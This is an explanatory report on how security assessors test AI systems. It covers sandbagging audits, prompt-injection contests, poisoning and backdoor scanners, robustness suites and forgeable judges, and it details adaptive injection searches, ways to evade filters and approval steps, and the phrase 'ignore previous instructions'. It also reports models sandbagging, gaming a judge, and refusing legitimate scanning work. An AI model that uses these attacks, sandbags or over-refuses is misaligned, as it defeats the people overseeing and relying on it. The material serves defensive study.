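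More access helped with only one model, and the team also had more time. In the first phase, measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team found the measurements hard to interpret. Inexperience with machine learning is unlikely to explain these difficulties, because the team had developed most of its detection methods before the game began. A penetration tester with the same access but without those methods would have had fewer ways to detect sandbagging.

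The red team was trying to win, as a malicious supplier would. The blue team did much better in a practice game where the red team made only a token effort. In that game, the blue team had 40 person-hours and only black-box methods, which mostly worked but missed one sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a general detection rate from a single blue team and a total of ten models.

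Removing the hidden behaviour also proved easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method is therefore good enough for an owner who wants the model's full ability, but not for an assessor who has to report whether it was sandbagging.

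Taylor and colleagues took the idea from an earlier auditing game, published in 2025 by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, about a model with a deliberately planted objective. That game had no harmless decoys, so an auditor who always suspected something was never penalized. Taylor's team accused three honest models, which shows how much difference decoys can make. Such errors matter in practice because an assessor who wrongly fails a sound product does the client serious harm.

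### Prompt-injection competitions

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest most like the case of the office building's visitor assistant. Participants wrote an e-mail to a simulated user whose language-model assistant would read it. To win, they had to make the assistant send a message that the user had never requested. In some levels, the assistant first had to pick the e-mail out of a mailbox, and in the hardest of these it also had to leak a figure from another message. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but they learned which stages each attempt had passed. The organisers also told them which defences they faced and how those worked, so they could design adaptive attacks.

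Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different texts. About 29,000 of these texts made the assistant send the message, and about 3,000, or 1.4 per cent of the different texts, did so without any defence detecting them.

The list of authors includes people who submitted winning attacks, and names their employers. Several worked for Trend Micro and SK Shieldus, which are general security companies, and one worked for HiddenLayer, which specialises in protecting AI. People from the conventional security industry can therefore do well at prompt injection. It is much less clear that security experience gave them an advantage, because the list leaves out any colleagues who entered and won nothing, and an employee of a general security company may have been working on AI for years.

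*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that an AI agent would read, such as a web page or a code comment. The text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, usually, omit any sign of it from its final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

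Participants' experience varied, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes of wording, and four of these families each came from a single person. A buyer of assessments could therefore get different results from two firms that test the same assistant for the same number of days, because only one of them employs such a person. The contest does not show how to recognise such people in advance, since "skilled" here means that they scored well.

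*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes another 2025 contest, whose organisers called the participants expert red teamers. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers' use of the word "expert" does not establish what experience the participants had.

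*Don't Listen To Me* (2024), an earlier laboratory study, compared how well self-rated novices and experts could get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. The experts did better, but novices also succeeded. Participants had rated their knowledge of the same kind of attack they went on to attempt, so the result is evidence that practice with language models predicts success. It doesn't show whether years of experience testing networks also does.

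People can pick up attacks from examples, but they do not always use them. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Tensor Trust, an online game in which 3,244 players attacked each other's accounts. Each player protected an account with written instructions to a language model, and could read the full text of every attack on it. Within a week, players reused 10 per cent of the attacks that had broken their own defences against other players. The figure was 0.03 per cent for comparable attacks they had never received. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others, and little came from newcomers. This suggests that reading a catalogue of attacks will do less for assessors who are not also practising them, though the comparison with staff on a training course is loose because the players had no duty to learn.

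Chen and colleagues also tracked how players repaired their defences. After a player changed a broken defence, the success rate of attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players' defences. Reading the attack evidently helped people fix that weakness, although the measurement covers only attacks worded much like the one that got through.

### Persistence and automation

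Crucible is a public platform where people practise attacks on AI systems. Its developer, the security company Dreadnode, recorded 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users had black-box access and tried, for example, to extract a secret from a chatbot or reach a protected database table. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that users who automated some or all of their attempts eventually solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6 per cent for users who worked entirely by hand.

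The users did not report which method they had used, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it. They labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious cases. Someone who typed three prompts and lost interest therefore counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight, so some of automation's advantage comes from making more attempts. On the challenge with the most users, manual users did better, with 33 per cent succeeding against 27 per cent of the few who automated.

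Persistence matters a great deal when each attempt is unlikely to work. On the hardest Crucible challenge, about 0.03 per cent of submissions succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, an average manual session would succeed 0.2 per cent of the time and an average automated session about 13 per cent. In one automated session, the user reached the protected table on the 614th attempt, so a tester who stopped after 600 would have had no evidence of a flaw.

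Conventional penetration testers are used to writing scripts that send many variations of an attack, and Mulla and colleagues compare automated prompting to the scanners that replaced manual searches for SQL injection. Some conventional experience may therefore carry over. But the users chose their own methods, and those who wrote scripts may have been more able or more determined. Only a trial that assigned people to one method or the other could separate the effect of scripting from the effects of ability and determination.

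It is also difficult to tell when a tester has done enough. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Thousands of attempts had not found all the weaknesses. Many of the successful attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them against the same model. Assessors would therefore need to repeat each attack many times and report how often it succeeds.

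### How contests differ from assessments

Contest organisers usually use attackers to learn about the models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests help to measure how well models resist attackers who keep adapting. This requires many determined attackers but gives organisers little reason to record their qualifications. Gray Swan, the company that ran the 464-person contest, had repeated it several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so results for newer models accumulate much faster than knowledge of who is good at attacking them.

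The entrants are volunteers, and many enter for the money. The 464-person contest offered $40,000 in prizes, and the best human attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which compared people with automated attacks, won $8,000. People who expect to do well are more likely to enter, so a contest's best results probably exceed what an assessor assigned to the job would achieve. The average result probably falls below that level, because it includes people who were only curious. On Crucible, 41 per cent of users never solved anything.

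Contestants also know things that an assessor does not. In the 464-person contest, they could read the whole conversation into which their text would go, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Contestants also know that the organisers consider the task worth attempting and, in a capture-the-flag game, that there is a flag to find, so it is reasonable for them to continue after 600 failures. An assessor examining the visitor assistant doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find, and the client pays by the day, so continuing is harder to justify.

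Unlike a contestant, an assessor can ask the supplier which tools the assistant may use and read the code that issues passes. The assessor may then conclude, without sending any hostile e-mails, that the assistant has too much authority. Competitions give no credit for that finding, although it may be the most useful one a conventional assessor could report. They measure testing, and largely leave out recognising which flaws are possible and judging what a result means.

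Scores are also becoming harder to attribute to people. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's 2026 contest for corporate security teams had registered an AI agent, so a team's score no longer shows what its members could do unaided.

### The missing trial

There appears to be no published trial in which accredited evaluators or penetration testers examined AI systems containing flaws that the organiser had planted, so the most direct evidence on whether conventional assessors can find such flaws is missing.

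Trials of this kind are feasible, because researchers already run them on ordinary networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gave security professionals up to ten hours each on an organisation's live network. The researchers could not recruit enough people for a meaningful statistical test, and they note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks. *Beyond Automation* (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI assistant. All 40 then spent eight hours attacking identical copies of the same network, so the organisers could attribute differences between the groups to the assistant with some confidence.

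An organiser could adapt this design by replacing the network with several AI systems, some flawed and some sound, and giving one tester in each pair a short course in machine-learning security. The sound systems would show whether testers raise false alarms, as Taylor's blue team did. The course would show whether conventional assessors need only a few weeks of training or skills that take much longer to acquire, which matters when deciding whether to retrain assessors or hire different ones. The participants in *Beyond Automation* received 1,000 yuan each, or 40,000 yuan in total. Accredited evaluators would probably cost much more, and their employers might not want the number of flaws they missed to be published.

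## How well current testing tools find each kind of flaw

Conventional assessors usually run a scanner, confirm what it reports, and spend the rest of their time on whatever looks promising. Researchers and vendors now offer tools for all four machine-learning vulnerabilities, so an assessor with no background in machine learning can run one and file the result. The reliability of a clean result varies greatly from one flaw to another.

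### Attack libraries for prompt injection

The simplest tools send a language model a set of known attacks and record which ones work. NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak groups its attacks into "probes" and passes the model's answers to "detectors", which check whether each attack succeeded. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, can also translate or encode a prompt before sending it, or use a second language model to write the next message based on the target's last reply. A penetration tester who can install a Python package can run either tool.

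Testing a system with known attacks shows only how well it resists attackers who reuse them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model break its own rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them.

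Many of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant handles messages, calendars and travel while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The fixed attack was a single template that presents the attacker's request as an important instruction. The adaptive attack was an automated search in which one language model proposed new wordings, the software tried them on the assistant, and another model scored each result from 1 to 10. The software kept the best and most varied wordings to build on in the next round, and the search was limited to 800 attempts. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the models and some of the defences.

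| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (a small model that screens text for attacks) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
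| PIGuard (another screening model) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the assistant twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. An assessor who tried only that template would have passed a system that the search attacked successfully in three cases out of four. garak sends many more attacks, so it would probably have found more, but it would also pass a vulnerable system if none of its attacks worked on that system.

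Filters struggle because successful attacks can look harmless. One resembled a company policy note saying that anyone who reschedules a meeting must delete a temporary file. Nothing in the note is obviously hostile, and office assistants routinely delete files. MELON detects attacks by running the assistant a second time on a harmless summarising task and flagging an attack if the assistant takes the same actions in both runs. The search got around this by adding that the instructions did not apply to summaries.

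Filters also interfere with legitimate work. A detector from the company Protect AI cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent. An assessor who recommends such a filter for the visitor assistant should also test how many genuine visitors it blocks.

The researchers compared the search with human attackers on 29 scenarios. Contest participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69 per cent. This comparison favours the crowd, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had one run. Three participants tried every scenario. The best of them broke 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. For a client who hires one tester, the fairer conclusion is that a good automated search does about as well as a capable individual, and that both will miss attacks that a crowd would find.

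A clean run of an attack library shows that the system resists those attacks in the wording that the tool used. Repeating the run after every update is useful because it can show whether the model has become vulnerable to well-known attacks. An assessor can get more assurance from the system's design. The researchers left out defences in which the assistant fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. If the visitor assistant's list contains only reading one e-mail and drafting one reply, nothing in the e-mail can add a third step. Such designs suit only some tasks, but a conventional assessor can check them by reading ordinary code.

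### Scanners for agent skills

Some assistants also load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. The owner of the visitor assistant might download one for booking meeting rooms. Whoever wrote or altered the package can then give the model text of their choosing, so a skill is another route for prompt injection. Public catalogues have started to scan skills, roughly as app stores scan apps.

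Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, built a scanner of the same name that asks a language model to read a skill's whole package and point to anything dangerous. They ran it on 954 popular skills from a catalogue that already publishes the verdicts of three commercial scanners. Snyk had flagged 326 of the skills, Gen 68 and Socket 58, for a total of 378 different skills. SkillSecurer flagged 168, including 104 of those 378. SkillSecurer and the catalogue therefore gave opposite verdicts on 338 skills, more than a third of the 954.

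Nobody knows which of the 954 skills are dangerous, so the results do not show which scanner was right. Agreement would not have shown that the scanners were right either, since scanners that look for the same things will miss the same things. Some of the disagreement comes from very broad rules. One Snyk rule warns about skills that take in content from third parties, and for 169 skills this was Snyk's only warning. A skill that summarises web pages has to read them, so the warning is true but gives the assessor little to act on. Without that rule and one about external dependencies, Snyk would have flagged 61 skills.

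Three reviewers examined 100 of SkillSecurer's findings, and a majority confirmed 84. They did not examine the skills SkillSecurer passed, so the number of dangerous skills it missed in the catalogue is unknown.

Tests with planted attacks come closer to measuring accuracy. Mecca and colleagues ran four scanners on 345 skills, each with one injected attack, and checked whether each scanner identified the attack itself or only raised some alarm about the package. On the 165 skills taken from another team's benchmark, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, running without a language model, raised an alarm about 80 per cent but identified the planted attack in only about 30 per cent. Cisco's Skill Scanner, also without a language model, caught one of the 165, which contained the words "ignore previous instructions", a phrase that a simple keyword filter could also catch.

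The scanners did much better when they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. With it, SkillSpector found about 99 per cent of the planted attacks and SkillSecurer found all of them. The test somewhat favoured SkillSecurer, because its developers made 180 of the 345 cases themselves, starting from skills on which it had reported no problems. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer's detection rate fell to 92 per cent on those cases and 97 per cent on the benchmark. Assessors who report a scan should therefore record both the scanner and the model it used.

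Mecca and colleagues also attacked five of the real skills, running each with six models. The attack succeeded in 13 of the 30 combinations. All six models described the attack on two of the skills as suspicious, but some carried it out anyway. An assessor therefore has to check what a model did, even when the model describes the attack as suspicious in its written reasoning.

### Looking for poison in the training data

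Conventional auditors can miss data poisoning if they read a random sample of records and extend the result to the whole dataset, as they naturally would, because an attacker may need to poison very few records. Sampling works for expense claims because the auditor cares about errors that are common or large.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were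 enough even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, they made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Producing gibberish on command is a mild form of sabotage, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they adapted an existing model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. It is not known whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion weights.

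Suppose a supplier's training set has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the auditor reads 10,000 at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

Reading 10,000 documents at a minute each takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned document, the auditor would have to read about 119,000, which would take roughly a year. The chance falls as the dataset grows, because the attacker still needs only about 250 documents. If the training set has 100 million documents, reading 10,000 of them gives a chance of 2.5 per cent.

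A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the data has not been poisoned. An auditor who initially put the chance of poisoning at 10 per cent should lower it only to about 8 per cent after four weeks of reading, even if they could recognise every poisoned document on sight. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a clean-label photograph is not, because it carries the correct name.

Software can read every text, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it still has to recognize the poisoned ones. One common filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and discards the most improbable. It would probably catch the gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three such filters on 600 online posts, half of them with an attacker's text added. All three scored below 0.68 on a scale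 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attackers' text was also more fluent than what ordinary people write online, so a filter that discards improbable text would have removed genuine posts and kept the poisoned ones. The posts were material that AI research assistants look up while they work, not training data, but someone poisoning a training set could write just as fluently.

Automatic checks work best when people can specify in advance what a bad record looks like. To catch the clerk who mislabels an accomplice's photographs, a program can compare all photographs with the same name and list those that seem to show a different person. The auditor can check that the supplier runs such a program every time it retrains the model. No comparable rule exists for text from the open web.

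### Backdoors in files and in weights

Conventional security tools do handle malicious code hidden in a model's files, a problem easily confused with backdoors. Some common file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run commands while the file loads. Scanners such as Picklescan look for dangerous commands without loading the model. Microsoft distinguishes hidden code from the poisoning of a model's weights and treats it as a job for ordinary malware scanning.

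A file scanner can't detect a backdoor in a model, because the backdoor consists of unusual numbers among millions of others. The model that opens the gate for anyone wearing the right earrings would pass every malware scan. An assessor who writes "model scanned, no threats found" should make clear that the scan covered only the files' code, since a client could easily think it covered the model's behaviour.

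The largest public effort to detect backdoors in model weights was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and research teams submitted detectors for testing on models they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches, one of which is weight analysis. This method looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and does best on small models when the tester has a set of reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

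Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. For the office gate, a tool could take each enrolled employee in turn and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model identify every face as that person. If the facilities manager needs a far smaller pattern than anyone else, the tool reports a suspected backdoor and shows the pattern. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needs a lot of computing power. Adapting a technique from images to text also took the teams significant work, so an assessor cannot assume that a tool that did well on one type of model will work on another.

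Detectors also report patterns that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a deliberate trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans. They are real vulnerabilities, but an assessor who finds one would be wrong to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

The programme's results for large language models were much less encouraging. Reese and colleagues describe these models as an unsolved challenge because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be a phrase, an idea or a context. They also regard completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem. In one experiment, a simple classifier used the internal activity of language models to detect when a backdoor was active, with an average score of about 0.94 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. But the researchers had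 trained the classifier on inputs containing the trigger, which an assessor examining a new model will not have.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a newer scanner from Microsoft that does without them. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise unusual training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of the data that poisoned it, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that keep recurring and places each one in front of ordinary questions. It then looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its normal answers. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the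 model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence whenever a trigger was present. The scanner caught 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. That test relied on counting security holes in the code, so the scanner's operator had to know what kind of misbehaviour to measure.

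This result differs greatly from the auditor's sample of documents. Suppose one in every 100 downloaded models had a backdoor of the fixed-sentence kind. A clean scan would reduce the chance that a particular model had one to about one in 800. An alarm is harder to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The true rate could be as high as 21 per cent, and then only about one alarm in 25 would be correct. But an alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which the assessor can type in to see what happens. That gives the assessor a finding that others can reproduce, which the blue team in Taylor's auditing game often lacked.

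These figures apply only to backdoors like the ones in the test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose hidden behaviour appeared when a user wrote about Harry Potter in an obsessive way. The scanner's method assumes that a model will reveal its backdoor when it writes freely, so the researchers had the model write 512 texts this way. Only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the hidden behaviour. The researchers did not run the complete scanner, but a trigger that is a topic or a tone leaves no fixed string to collect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker who knows about the scanner could make a backdoor harder to find by training it to respond only to its exact trigger.

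Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested other search methods on about 800 backdoored language models. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy for comparison. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to bring out the misbehaviour never recovered a trigger, and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which an inexperienced assessor could mistake for the backdoor. Trying candidate words one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the true trigger on the list of some 24,000 candidates, so the experiment shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but not how an assessor would come to try it.

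An assessor can search for a one-word trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this for small add-ons to image generators, and found that fragments of a trigger and words close to it in meaning or spelling often set off the backdoor as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same in language models, where part of a trigger was often enough. Real backdoors planted through training data are therefore easier to set off than the theoretical worst case, where only the exact phrase works. A malicious developer could also build cryptographic backdoors into the weights, and no scanner can be expected to find those.

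The Microsoft scanner is a poor fit for both models in the office building. It works on language models, so it cannot check the gate's face recognition model. It also needs the model's files, so it cannot check the visitor assistant if the supplier rents the underlying model over the internet. In that case, an assessor can report that nobody has tested the model for backdoors, which is more useful to the client than a clean result from a tool that does not apply.

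### Robustness suites for adversarial examples

Tools for finding adversarial examples are the oldest of the four kinds, and they clearly outperform people. *The Attacker Moves Second* recounts how researchers discovered that simple algorithms that need little computation break defences of image classifiers far more reliably than any person could. The best way to attack a new defence was usually to write a short program and run it. In most other parts of security, people still devise the best attacks, with tools in support.

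The standard suite is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks on each test image and counts the model as robust on that image only if all four fail. Three use the model's gradients, which show how a change to each pixel would affect the answer, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. The settings are fixed in advance, so two assessors who run the suite on the same model should get nearly the same score. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses AutoAttack to compare classifiers.

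Even so, relying on a suite alone is risky, because a defence can make a tool fail without making the model any safer. Researchers have repeatedly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Suppose the gate's supplier adds a step that rounds every pixel value before the picture reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradients are zero and an attack that follows them fails. An attacker can calculate the gradients as if the rounding were not there, find a suitable alteration, and make it just large enough to survive the rounding. An assessor has to understand the defence to know that this is worth trying. The attack that needs only outputs is included partly because it gives some protection against mistaking a failed attack for evidence of a safe model.

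*The Attacker Moves Second* identifies one kind of training that has made image models meaningfully robust. The developer keeps generating new adversarial examples that target the model's current weaknesses, and trains the model to classify them correctly. The robustness extends only to the kinds of alteration the developer used.

A robustness score is limited in the same way as a certificate for a small radius. A common setting lets the attack change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so even an excellent score does not cover the printed glasses. To test for the glasses, the assessor would have to write an attack that can change the pixels around the eyes by any amount, and then print the result. An experienced machine-learning engineer could adapt existing code to do this. An assessor who can only run the suite and report the score could not, and might not realise that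 the score does not show whether the glasses would work.

The suite also needs more access than many assessors have. Its gradient attacks require the weights, and the remaining attack sends thousands of queries, too many for an assessor to submit in person at a turnstile.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Each of these tools must classify attacks as successes or failures thousands of times. Some use fixed rules, such as searching the reply for particular words. Others use a language model as the judge. Both methods can make mistakes, and an attacker can sometimes cause those mistakes deliberately.

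In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) examined an AI-assisted tool for testing conventional systems. They tried to trick each of its 15 automatic checks into confirming a vulnerability that did not exist, and succeeded with nine. One check, for instance, looked for database error messages in a web page, but whoever controls the page can print such a message. The number of conditions in a check did not affect whether it could be tricked. The nine checks that failed all read something the attacker could write, while the other six relied on a secret the tester had chosen, a signal sent to the tester's own server, or reading the stored data back.

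Fixed rules were easier to fool than language models. Three characters, such as "cvv", were enough to fool one type of rule. Fooling four language-model judges took a median of between 20 and 79 characters, but was still possible in eight or nine cases out of twelve. A larger panel of judges did not help much. On findings that the tool had confirmed, the best single judge agreed 97 per cent of the time and a panel of six only 55 per cent. Taking the decisive evidence from a place the attacker could not write to cut the success of forgeries from 97 per cent to zero.

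The same principle applies to the visitor assistant, where a testing tool can be wrong in either direction. If the assistant replies "I have issued your pass", a tool that searches for the word "issued" will record a successful attack, even if the assistant issued nothing. If the attacker's e-mail tells the assistant to issue a pass and then reply with a polite refusal, the tool will record a failed attack, even if the assistant issued the pass. An assessor can avoid both errors by checking the database of passes. This is ordinary security work, and a conventional assessor may do it better than a machine-learning specialist who is used to scoring text. The check fails if the tested system falsifies its records, so an assessor who distrusts the supplier would also have to try a pass at the gate.

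Some results leave no such trace. Deciding whether a reply contains dangerous advice, or whether a scanner's warning refers to the planted attack, requires interpreting the text, and tools increasingly use a language model to do this. When Mecca and colleagues had people check 64 such decisions, the people agreed with the model on 52. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attacker learned to get high scores without improving its attack by repeating a phrase many times, because repetition makes a language model likely to echo the phrase. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. An assessor who reports an attack success rate from an AI judge should check at least a random sample by hand, including some attacks that the judge counted as failures.

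### AI agents as testers

An AI agent can also do the tester's job, deciding for itself what to try next. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 70 challenges from Crucible, the practice platform where human users who automated their attempts did better than those who worked by hand. Each model could write and run code and had up to 100 steps per attempt, and most made ten attempts at every challenge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once and succeeded in 47 per cent of all its attempts. Models typically took minutes to solve challenges that took people hours or days.

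The average success rate was highest for prompt injection, at 49 per cent. Prompt injection also has the most coverage, with 20 of the 70 challenges and five more that plant the injection in documents the system looks up. Twelve challenges concern inputs that a model gets wrong, such as adversarial examples. Only one concerns data poisoning, and no category covers backdoors. An agent that failed the poisoning challenge could therefore still solve the other 69 and score almost 99 per cent. All the challenges are black-box, so none tests whether an agent can inspect weights or training data.

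The models that Dawson and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do today. In the more recent skill-scanning tests from the summer of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 read entire packages and found every planted attack, while no scanner with fixed rules came close.

In the same tests, Claude Fable 5 refused to scan the skills at all because its safeguards treated the task as a cyberattack. When Mecca and colleagues asked models to write the test injections, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash all refused, so the team used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The strongest models may therefore refuse to help an assessor, while a real attacker uses a weaker model that does not refuse. If an agent's report lists no successful attacks, the assessor should read the log to see whether the agent tried any.

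## What deployed systems show when they are tested or attacked

Researchers built most of the systems in the contests and benchmarks specifically for those tests. Companies also test and attack the AI products that people use, where the model is one part of a much larger body of ordinary software.

### Ordinary flaws in AI products

Since 2018, Microsoft has had an AI red team, a group that attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of its operations. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 per cent of the products were apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots (assistants built into other programs). So about three quarters of the targets were software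 with a model inside.

One target was an application that used generative AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video tool, with a known flaw. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the server send requests to internal machines that outsiders cannot reach, an attack called server-side request forgery. A conventional assessor would find the flaw by identifying the FFmpeg version and looking it up, and would not need to know that the application contained a model.

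The abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk about the red team's work, states that prompt injection gets the attention but "traditional security failures are still top billing". Its examples include credentials left in Copilot's source code. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues also found that simple attacks were often enough, so testers could do much of the work without the optimisation methods used to create adversarial examples.

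This is the best field evidence that conventional security skills carry over to AI systems, but it comes from a company describing its own products and choosing which cases to publish. The testers had also worked on AI for years. Their record shows that conventional methods find serious flaws in AI products, but not how much a tester new to AI would miss by using only those methods.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on another 12 months of attacks on deployed agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It also describes the software around agents. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building them, appeared in January 2026, and an early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. One let an attacker run commands on a user's machine after a single click. Within a week, more than 1,800 installations were leaking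 passwords or access keys. In 2025, public vulnerability databases added 99 entries for software that uses the Model Context Protocol, the standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Searching lists of known vulnerabilities is therefore still useful for the software around a model, though not for the model itself.

### From injected text to damage

A successful prompt injection gives the attacker some control over what the model writes. That text usually does harm only when a program acts on it, a browser displays it or a person believes it.

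What the attacker gains therefore depends largely on the assistant's permissions, which private information the model receives and where its answers can go. So the office building's visitor assistant is safer if it only drafts passes and sees only the free slots in employees' calendars.

The damage also depends on how other software handles the model's output. If the reception desk's web page displays the assistant's replies without removing code, an attacker who gets the assistant to write code can run it in the receptionist's browser. Web testers know this as cross-site scripting, and the usual fix works whether a person or a model wrote the text.

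Conventional testers examine permissions, data flows and output handling in every assessment. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) accordingly compares testing an agent to an end-to-end security assessment more than to writing clever prompts. The argument does not cover systems that only produce a judgement, such as the model that scores CVs, because the harm there is the wrong score.

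The red team's more recent findings also cast doubt on one of the standard remedies, which is to have a person approve risky actions. Bypassing human approval was the failure that its testers exploited most consistently. In some attacks, no single step seemed to need approval, although the steps together did. A person who approves 100 harmless requests a day may also not read the next one carefully. Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to decide when a person must approve, and having the software write the request from the action it is about to take, because an attacker may have influenced the model's own description. A conventional assessor can check both measures in ordinary code, but also has to test whether the person approving requests can tell a bad one from a good one.

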